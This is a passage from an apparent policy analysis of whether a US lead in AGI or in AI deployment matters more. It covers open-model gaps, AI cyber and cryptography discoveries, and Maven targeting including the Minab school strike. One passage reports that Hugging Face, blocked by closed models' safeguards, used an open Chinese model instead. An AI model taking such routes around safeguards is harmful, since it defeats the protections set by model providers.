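A country with AGI could lose power as well as gain it. An accident might do the most harm in the country where it happened, and if citizens suddenly lost their jobs, their government could be too busy at home to use its lead abroad. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society partly for this reason.

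He also sets conditions for turning AGI into power. The AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. He says the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. Suppose an AGI designed an excellent submarine detector that cost more to build and maintain than the aircraft and ships already doing the job. The navy would have made a scientific advance without gaining much power at sea. In Fearon's example, an AGI has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but someone would still have to build the factories, settle many small disagreements over the design, and work out how an army should use the drones.

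Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he also thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because so much of what it requires has civilian uses. A country might then be ahead without knowing it, and would struggle to use a lead in negotiations if its rival didn't believe the lead was real.

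### When an economic lead keeps growing

A country could also win slowly, by becoming so rich that its rivals could no longer compete. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND of when a temporary lead in AGI would fade and when it would keep growing. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Each advantage shrinks as the follower copies and adopts, at rates *a* and *b* a year. But wider use provides experience that improves the AI, with strength *β*, and better AI is easier to deploy, with strength *ρ*. As long as hardware isn't in short supply, and once the initial head start has ended, the two advantages change like this:

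- Yearly change in *x* = *βz* − *ax*
- Yearly change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

Both advantages eventually disappear if the feedback, *βρ*, is smaller than the decay, *ab*, and keep growing if it is larger. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The feedback is 0.005 and the decay is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In another, *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The feedback is 0.81 and the decay is 0.04, so the leader pulls away, even though the AI in that example is no more productive than a person and doesn't improve itself. An intelligence explosion would be one way to gain a lasting economic advantage, but ordinary use and reinvestment could be enough.

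Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, with initial leads of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in roughly a fifth of the simulations, and the length of the initial lead made little difference to that share. In the rest, it affected how far the economies diverged. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 46 per cent of the simulations with a three-month lead and 62 per cent of those with a 24-month lead.

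These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for AGI. Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and if *a* and *b* are both 0.2, that assumption alone makes the leader pull away about 83 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. It is mainly useful for showing that the strength of the feedback between use and improvement may matter more than a few extra months at the start.

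Even a hundredfold economic advantage wouldn't remove the limits that Fearon describes. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, and the United States still cannot make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Such an advantage would matter much more in trade, technology and influence over countries without nuclear weapons.

### How far ahead American models are

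Most recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the gap at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

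Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, found that open models were about three months behind closed ones on 3 December. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days before that date. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grew because no better open model followed.

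The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems somewhat larger in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of 16 October.

All these estimates fall well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. They also show no clear sign that the gap is growing, although AI now does much more of the research at American laboratories. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. This is some evidence against the idea that automated research is already making the American lead compound.

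The comparisons aren't strong evidence, because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been testing stronger ones, so the real American lead is probably longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

China's shortage of computing power also limits how widely it can use the models it has. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's recommended setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower than the best open model overall. The shortage matters a great deal for running an economy or automating research, though it may not matter for breaking into one network.

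### How followers catch up

Followers learn partly by copying. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* recounts that it also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by that weekend. The accusations don't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying.

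Copying has limits, because it is easier to reach a level that someone else has already demonstrated than to go beyond it. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year, but they would probably slow down as they ran out of better models to learn from. An American company could also keep its best model private so that nobody could distil it, but it would then give up the money and influence that come from selling it widely.

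Theft could close the gap even faster. Shortly before the cryptography announcement of 5 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) says such security can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. A country that stole a finished model would still need chips to run it and people who could develop it further.

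Developers of open models share their work with everyone, including their rivals. The best open models have also become useful for defence. When Hugging Face was attacked, it turned to closed American models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. Researchers also move between countries. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented ones. He also thinks self-improving AI could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else. Catching up might then be easy for China but nearly impossible for Britain or India.

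### Why the speed of fielding matters

A six-month lead in developing a capability is worth most when the leader can start using it quickly. Suppose the leader develops a capability in month 0 and a rival develops it in month 6. The leader will be the only one using it for six months, plus the time the rival takes to field it, minus the time the leader takes.

| Capability | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | How long only the leader can use it |
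|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon system | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months, starting in month 24 |
| Weapon system, faster rival | 24 months | 18 months | No time |
| Software | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months, starting in month 1 |
| Software, faster rival | 1 month | 3 weeks | A little under 6 months |

For the weapon system, a rival that fields equipment 25 per cent faster cancels the whole lead. A rival that is no faster still has two years to prepare a defence before the weapon is ready. Armed forces also usually receive new equipment gradually. If each side re-equips steadily over 24 months, the share of the leader's force that has the new equipment is never more than 25 percentage points above the rival's.

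With software, a 25 per cent difference in speed saves the rival only about a week. The leader can use the capability almost at once, while the rival is still working out how to build it, so this is the case where a short lead could be valuable.

Being first gives the greatest advantage when one user is enough to get the benefit. Most economic benefits of AI require millions of people to change how they work, but a single team can find flaws in software or weaknesses in encryption. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the first-mover advantage in cybersecurity "significant but perishable" in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A country that gets there first has only a short time to protect its own systems before others attack them, or to gain access to a rival's systems to deter it.

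### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, is a clear example of a capability that one user, such as an intelligence agency, can exploit without retraining an army. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, has tested it despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

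A government that finds a software flaw must choose whether to tell the software's maker. If American officials report the flaw, the repair protects American users, but also Chinese users of the same software. If they keep it secret, they may be able to use it for spying, but their own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. A secret flaw is therefore most valuable to a country that can protect itself without revealing that it knows about it, which is difficult when everyone uses the same browsers and operating systems.

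Anthropic soon had a rival. On 1 September, about five months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If open models trail Mythos Preview by the six to seven months that Epoch AI found in October, some should have reached a similar level by about November, though restricted models may be harder to match. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, could exploit flaws in Firefox before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 on each of six releases.

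In June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI attacks could be months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from malicious users. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

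Mythos Preview gave its first users a temporary advantage. By the autumn, such models mainly exposed everyone who used unpatched software to attack, including Americans. There is no public evidence that the months of restricted access changed the balance of power between the United States and China. Much of the benefit to defenders also depended on how quickly hospitals, banks and agencies installed security patches, so a country that was good at deployment could gain more from a short lead than one that was first but deployed poorly.

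### The weaknesses in cryptography

The second example is potentially more serious because cryptography protects so much else: bank transfers, software updates, private messages and government communications. AI had already made progress in this field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result threatened systems in use at the time.

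On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet today. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret.

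Three days earlier, the NSA had said that recent discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

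For a time, a few American companies and officials knew about weaknesses that others apparently did not. A government that could secretly read a rival's communications would have a considerable advantage in a crisis, though intelligence alone is rarely decisive. Britain was reading important German messages by 1941, but the war in Europe lasted until 1945. The Allies still needed armies and ships to act on what they learned, and they had to keep their success secret so that Germany wouldn't change its codes.

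Others are also likely to find these weaknesses, which have always been present in the mathematics. Two competing companies found weaknesses within a short time of each other, so neither could have kept a monopoly just by guarding its model. But both companies are American and have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors, so this doesn't show how soon a Chinese laboratory could do the same.

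American systems depend on this cryptography too, so they are also exposed. The companies and the government revealed that the weaknesses exist, which gave rivals a reason to look for them and to change their own systems, and gave American organisations a reason to change theirs quickly. The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report described in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

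Changing the standards will protect future messages, but not those a rival has already collected. Anyone who knew about the weaknesses early might keep some advantage for years after everyone had switched. The cryptographer Matthew Green was more optimistic in a July comment quoted by Willison (2026). Organisations were already replacing the old methods, so he thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, as long as it didn't also defeat all the alternatives.

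Based on what is publicly known so far, the discovery gave the United States a temporary advantage and left much of the world with a shared problem. That judgement could change, because outsiders don't know how many systems the weaknesses affect. The advantage would be closer to decisive if one government could break its rivals' cryptography, protect its own, and keep both secret for years.

### What evidence would settle the question

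The best public evidence on whether a lead compounds will come from the gap between American and Chinese models. If AI-run research is helping the leader pull away, the gap should grow as laboratories automate more of their work, first in ability and then in months. If the gap stayed at three to seven months through another year of rapid automation, that would be evidence against compounding. The comparison should include unreleased models, which independent evaluators working inside the companies could test. Sytsma also recommends measuring how quickly each side deploys AI and invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use, which would replace the guesses in his simulations with data.

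Governments could measure how long it takes to turn a new model into something their forces use regularly. They would need separate figures for hacking tools, logistics and weapons, because the value of a short lead depends on the differences between them, which an average would hide. Figures for both sides would be even more useful, though China is unlikely to publish its own.

Navies can partly test Fearon's argument by using AI to hunt their own submarines for months at a time while the crews do everything they can to escape. If AI could track nearly all of them continuously, the argument would be much weaker, especially if AI also succeeded in similar exercises against mobile launchers and decoys. The results would be secret, but outsiders might notice governments moving submarines to new waters, building more launchers or changing how they control their nuclear weapons.

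The cryptography findings will be another test. If researchers elsewhere find the same weaknesses within a few months, even very valuable discoveries may give only a short lead. If nobody else finds them for several years, the leading American laboratories are further ahead than comparisons of public models suggest. It will also matter how many banks, hospitals and government agencies have switched to the new standards by then.

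## What deployed AI has delivered so far

The case for deployment is easier to test than the case for AGI, because armed forces and companies already use AI and have published some results. The most complete military record is for the Maven Smart System, software American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. Its biggest test so far came in 2026, when the United States attacked Iran.

### What Maven does

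The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir took its place. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the system now combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

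1. Image-recognition models search the video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Language models came later, and Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. These models let staff ask questions about the battlefield in plain English and can look for patterns in thousands of sightings. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

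Much of the time AI saves is time analysts once spent gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting instantly and analysts kept working at their old pace, they could analyse about 33 times as much information.

The best-known measurement comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in American history. That team had more than 2,000 people, and the corps needed about 20. An exercise has no real enemy trying to hide or jam radios, and the count may leave out people who maintain the data and software. But even if another 180 people worked behind the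 scenes, the corps would have needed only a tenth of the staff. CSET, which published the original case study, gives much of the credit to how front-line soldiers, commanders and technology companies worked together. That fits Ding's view that organisations gain from a technology by changing how they work.

Other claims about speed are supported by less evidence. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats the claim without supporting data.

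Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since then, but at those rates an analyst who accepted all of Maven's identifications would make more mistakes than one who worked without them.

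### The air war against Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That averages about 340 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

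It is harder to tell how many of these strikes depended on Maven. CSIS says hitting 1,000 targets in a day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. American forces carried out that assault without Maven, so it is hard to see how the system could have raised their maximum number of strikes tenfold. The gain in planning time is easier to believe. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

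The Pentagon has also reported that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next during the war, and that at one point staff used about 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. Staff clearly wanted the tool, but these figures don't measure whether their choice of targets improved. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the extra use had achieved.

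### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg, describes the errors that led to the strike. Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry:

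- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls had separated the two by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The database still listed the site as military. Staff fed this entry into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.
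- Some officers expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date information. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten such specialists to one, and none reviewed the school.

People disagree about how much AI was to blame. The officials listed excessive reliance on it among the causes. Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had supplied old data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and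 that staff ignored the warnings to save time. If so, a better model would not have helped much, because people were already ignoring correct warnings.

The military could have made the same mistake with slower tools. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military misidentified its target. But when targeting speeds up, the same number of reviewers can check a smaller share of the targets. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten specialists two and a half working weeks, and one specialist about six months. Even a low error rate can mean many deaths at this scale. If 99.9 per cent of the targets had been correct, 13,000 strikes would still have included 13 mistakes. Faster targeting therefore made the civilian-harm teams more valuable just as the Pentagon was cutting them.

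AI may also help prevent such errors. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies.

UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold back their report on it until after the midterm elections, while both houses of Congress considered forcing its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without that report, the public has heard about Maven's successes from named officials, at conferences and online, but mostly from anonymous sources about its part in the strike.

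### Ukraine and Gaza

Ukrainian drones use AI to reach their targets when Russian jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, as it often does in the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. At those rates, a target that used to take five to ten drones would take fewer than two on average. The figures are estimates and don't come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller improvement would save a lot of drones.

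Finding a target without human help is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He sells these systems, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. Ukrainian drone companies also think the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high to let software make the final decision to strike.

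Israel reportedly used AI to choose which people to target in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10 per cent of these identifications were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

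If the officers are right, AI supplied targets faster than people could properly check them. A person still formally made the decision, but a 20-second review could catch little beyond the most obvious errors.

### Orders to go faster

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January, seven weeks before the war. It set up seven projects and gave each of them six months to produce a first demonstration:

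- **Fighting.** Swarm Forge looks for new ways to fight with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and managing battles, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations.
- **Intelligence.** Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant tries to make deterrence more responsive.
- **Office work.** GenAI.mil offers leading commercial models to the department's three million staff, and Enterprise Agents works out how to build agents for administrative tasks.

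The strategy also calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Offices that refuse the AI chief's requests for data must justify the refusal within a week, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He treated testing, along with contracting and data rules, as a source of delay, and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University.

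The department will judge its projects partly by how quickly they deploy AI and how much people use it. It also plans to measure their effect on missions, which is much harder but more informative, because a targeting tool could be deployed quickly and used widely and still lead its users to attack the wrong building.

*Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, also calls for speed but says more about testing. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It also tells agencies to use models from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

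In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who has argued elsewhere for putting adoption ahead of AGI, sees more continuity between the memo and President Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests. He worries more about whether this administration will follow its own rules. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is only now working out what it means to depend on technology it didn't design and cannot replicate.

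Neither document mentions AGI in its public text. Both are plans for deployment, but they also rely on companies continuing to improve their models.

### What gets in the way

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people who work in national security about these problems (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July, 16 in interviews and the rest online. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 per cent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Each could claim $150.

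The institute found participants through its professional networks and their recommendations, so they may be more interested in AI policy than most officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to the whole profession. The survey is better evidence of the obstacles experienced people face than of how much AI helps.

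#### Data and networks

Many respondents thought scattered and incompatible data held the armed forces back more than a shortage of chips or talent. For example, the military had the analyst's note about the Minab school, but not in the database its planners used.

Connections can fail too. The Cipher Brief reports that most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides the company's models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. Project ARIA, which the army announced in March, aims to build AI that works with poor communications or none, but it is still at an early stage. Ukraine's guidance software runs on the drone itself, so it can take over when the signal disappears.

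The Pentagon's larger plan is to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plan still had no guiding framework and that the services were duplicating one another's work.

#### Testing and procurement

Respondents also worried that the government can't test AI independently. Officials without their own measurements have to rely on suppliers' claims, and may trust a system too much or use it too little. Waiving tests can get a tool to soldiers sooner, but it doesn't give them more reason to trust it.

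About a quarter of the comments on constraints blamed slow procurement. Maven took nine years to go from an experiment to a permanent programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget, a change ordered in March 2026. The department has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system that helps commanders manage battles. That is a serious commitment to a successful tool, but Maven had the chance to demonstrate its value in a war, and most projects don't.

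#### Skills and trust

In their comments on what would help or hinder military use of AI, respondents mentioned people most often, and wanted soldiers and officials who understand what AI can do and where it fails. One thought the military that learned fastest would win even if its AI was slightly worse, which is similar to Ding's argument about skills.

Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that most AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a tool people trust in operations. But commanders might have reason to hesitate, as 62 per cent of respondents in the survey put decisions moving too fast for human command among their top three risks of military AI.

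Only 2 per cent of respondents saw no significant opportunity for AI in the armed forces, and 73 per cent chose cyber defence as one of the best opportunities. When asked what kind of AI to prioritise, 50 per cent chose systems with a narrow purpose. Only 10 per cent chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to AGI.

### When the supplier says no

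Even a country whose companies lead the world in AI can have trouble using their best models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The January strategy then required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military used Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which retells a New York Times report, Anthropic cut its restrictions from 25 pages to two. The company would not supply the military without assurances that its AI would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

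The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Pentagon suppliers had to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work, and the president told all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Meanwhile, Claude was still running inside Maven as American forces bombed Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained that the department had relied on a single AI company and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for those systems.

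In mid-July the air force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, the contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately. The NSA kept testing Mythos throughout because its officials thought American military networks would be much harder to repair without it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court and had mixed results at first, according to CSIS. In August, the contractors' new instructions still depended on the outcome of the case.

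The government's worry that a company could disable or weaken AI the armed forces rely on applies to every supplier. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days, so it needs companies that keep changing their products, but a company could also use an update to weaken a model. The June memorandum addresses this by requiring the government's approval for any material change. Officials would then have to test each update quickly enough to meet the 30-day target, and the survey's respondents say they lack the testing staff. They could keep an older model they had already tested, but they would give up some of the benefits of leading at the frontier.

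Using several suppliers would make a dispute with one company less damaging, but it would also mean more systems to test and connect. It would not settle who decides the limits on military AI, a decision Nguyen thinks Congress should make. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing access to one of the world's leading AI companies. The dispute matters to the choice between racing and deployment because an American company could build the first AGI and the armed forces might still be unable to use it.

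### Use across the economy

The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index from April, which ranked the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Singapore and 54 per cent for the United Arab Emirates. The United States has the best models but is far from the heaviest user of AI, as advocates of deployment complain. However, nobody expects Singapore to overtake the United States as a military power soon, so adoption rates alone are a poor measure of a country's strength.

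Adoption rates also don't measure how much users gain, and a small gain could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Suppose AI makes a quarter of the economy 2 per cent more productive in a year when output per hour grows by 2.5 per cent overall. AI then accounts for half a percentage point of that growth, but statisticians can't observe the roughly 2 per cent growth that would have occurred without it.

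#### Building AI and using it

Part of the recent growth comes from building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. The wages of American electricians and builders count towards GDP as soon as they do the work. Chips from Taiwan add much less, because statisticians count them as investment but then subtract them as imports.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related spending accounted for about 38 per cent of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. The estimate is disputed, and it measures what companies spent, not how much more work anyone got done with AI.

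These construction gains don't settle the argument for either side. Companies build data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and spending for either purpose raises GDP in the same way. The spending would also stop raising GDP if investors lost confidence, whereas a hospital that had learned to treat more patients with the same staff would keep that gain.

#### Whether weak gains would count against deployment

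Slow economic results would fit Ding's theory, since businesses need years to train people and change how they work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised around computers. American adoption of AI is at 28 per cent, so much of its deployment is still to come.

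But advocates can't use that answer forever, because it would excuse any disappointing result. The firms that adopted AI first offer an early test. If their productivity doesn't grow faster over the next few years than that of similar firms without AI, the case for wider use will be weaker. It would also be weaker if many more companies adopted AI and their profits didn't improve.

The delay matters more if AGI is close, because a programme that needs ten years to produce results might be overtaken before then. Even then, weak gains alone would not favour a race, because an AGI would face many of the same obstacles unless it could remove them itself.

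The military evidence of what AI can do is more encouraging. Maven let a small team do the work of a very large one, and guidance software appears to have made Ukrainian drones much more effective. In both cases, soldiers and engineers built the technology around a specific job and kept improving it. Commanders can also order a whole headquarters to change how it works, which is harder to do across an economy. That authority made rapid deployment possible in the Iran war, but it also let the Pentagon speed up targeting while removing most of the people who checked for civilians.

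## Whether China is racing to AGI or to deployment

Both sides of the American debate cite China. Aschenbrenner expected its leaders to recognize the importance of AGI and race for it, while Schmidt and Xu thought China was gaining ground by putting ordinary AI to use. Each side can find evidence for its view, because China's government, companies and armed forces don't all have the same aims.

### What the government has said

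China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), has told every ministry and province to carry out its AI Plus initiative. The council aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The devices counted towards these targets include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables, so someone who replaced an old phone might count without working any differently. The targets are therefore easy to mistake for the share of the economy that uses AI, which they don't measure. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration, and that regions have leeway over what to do.

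AI Plus does not mention AGI, as Transformer notes, but it does call for research into basic theory, new model designs, AI chips and very large computing clusters. A country would need all of these whether it was trying to build AGI or only wanted good models of its own.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets Chinese policy for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, finds this wording deliberately cautious, with no suggestion that AGI is near or that any one route will lead to it. The new plan concentrates on productive uses of AI, whereas the previous one treated AI mainly as frontier science. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* observed that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

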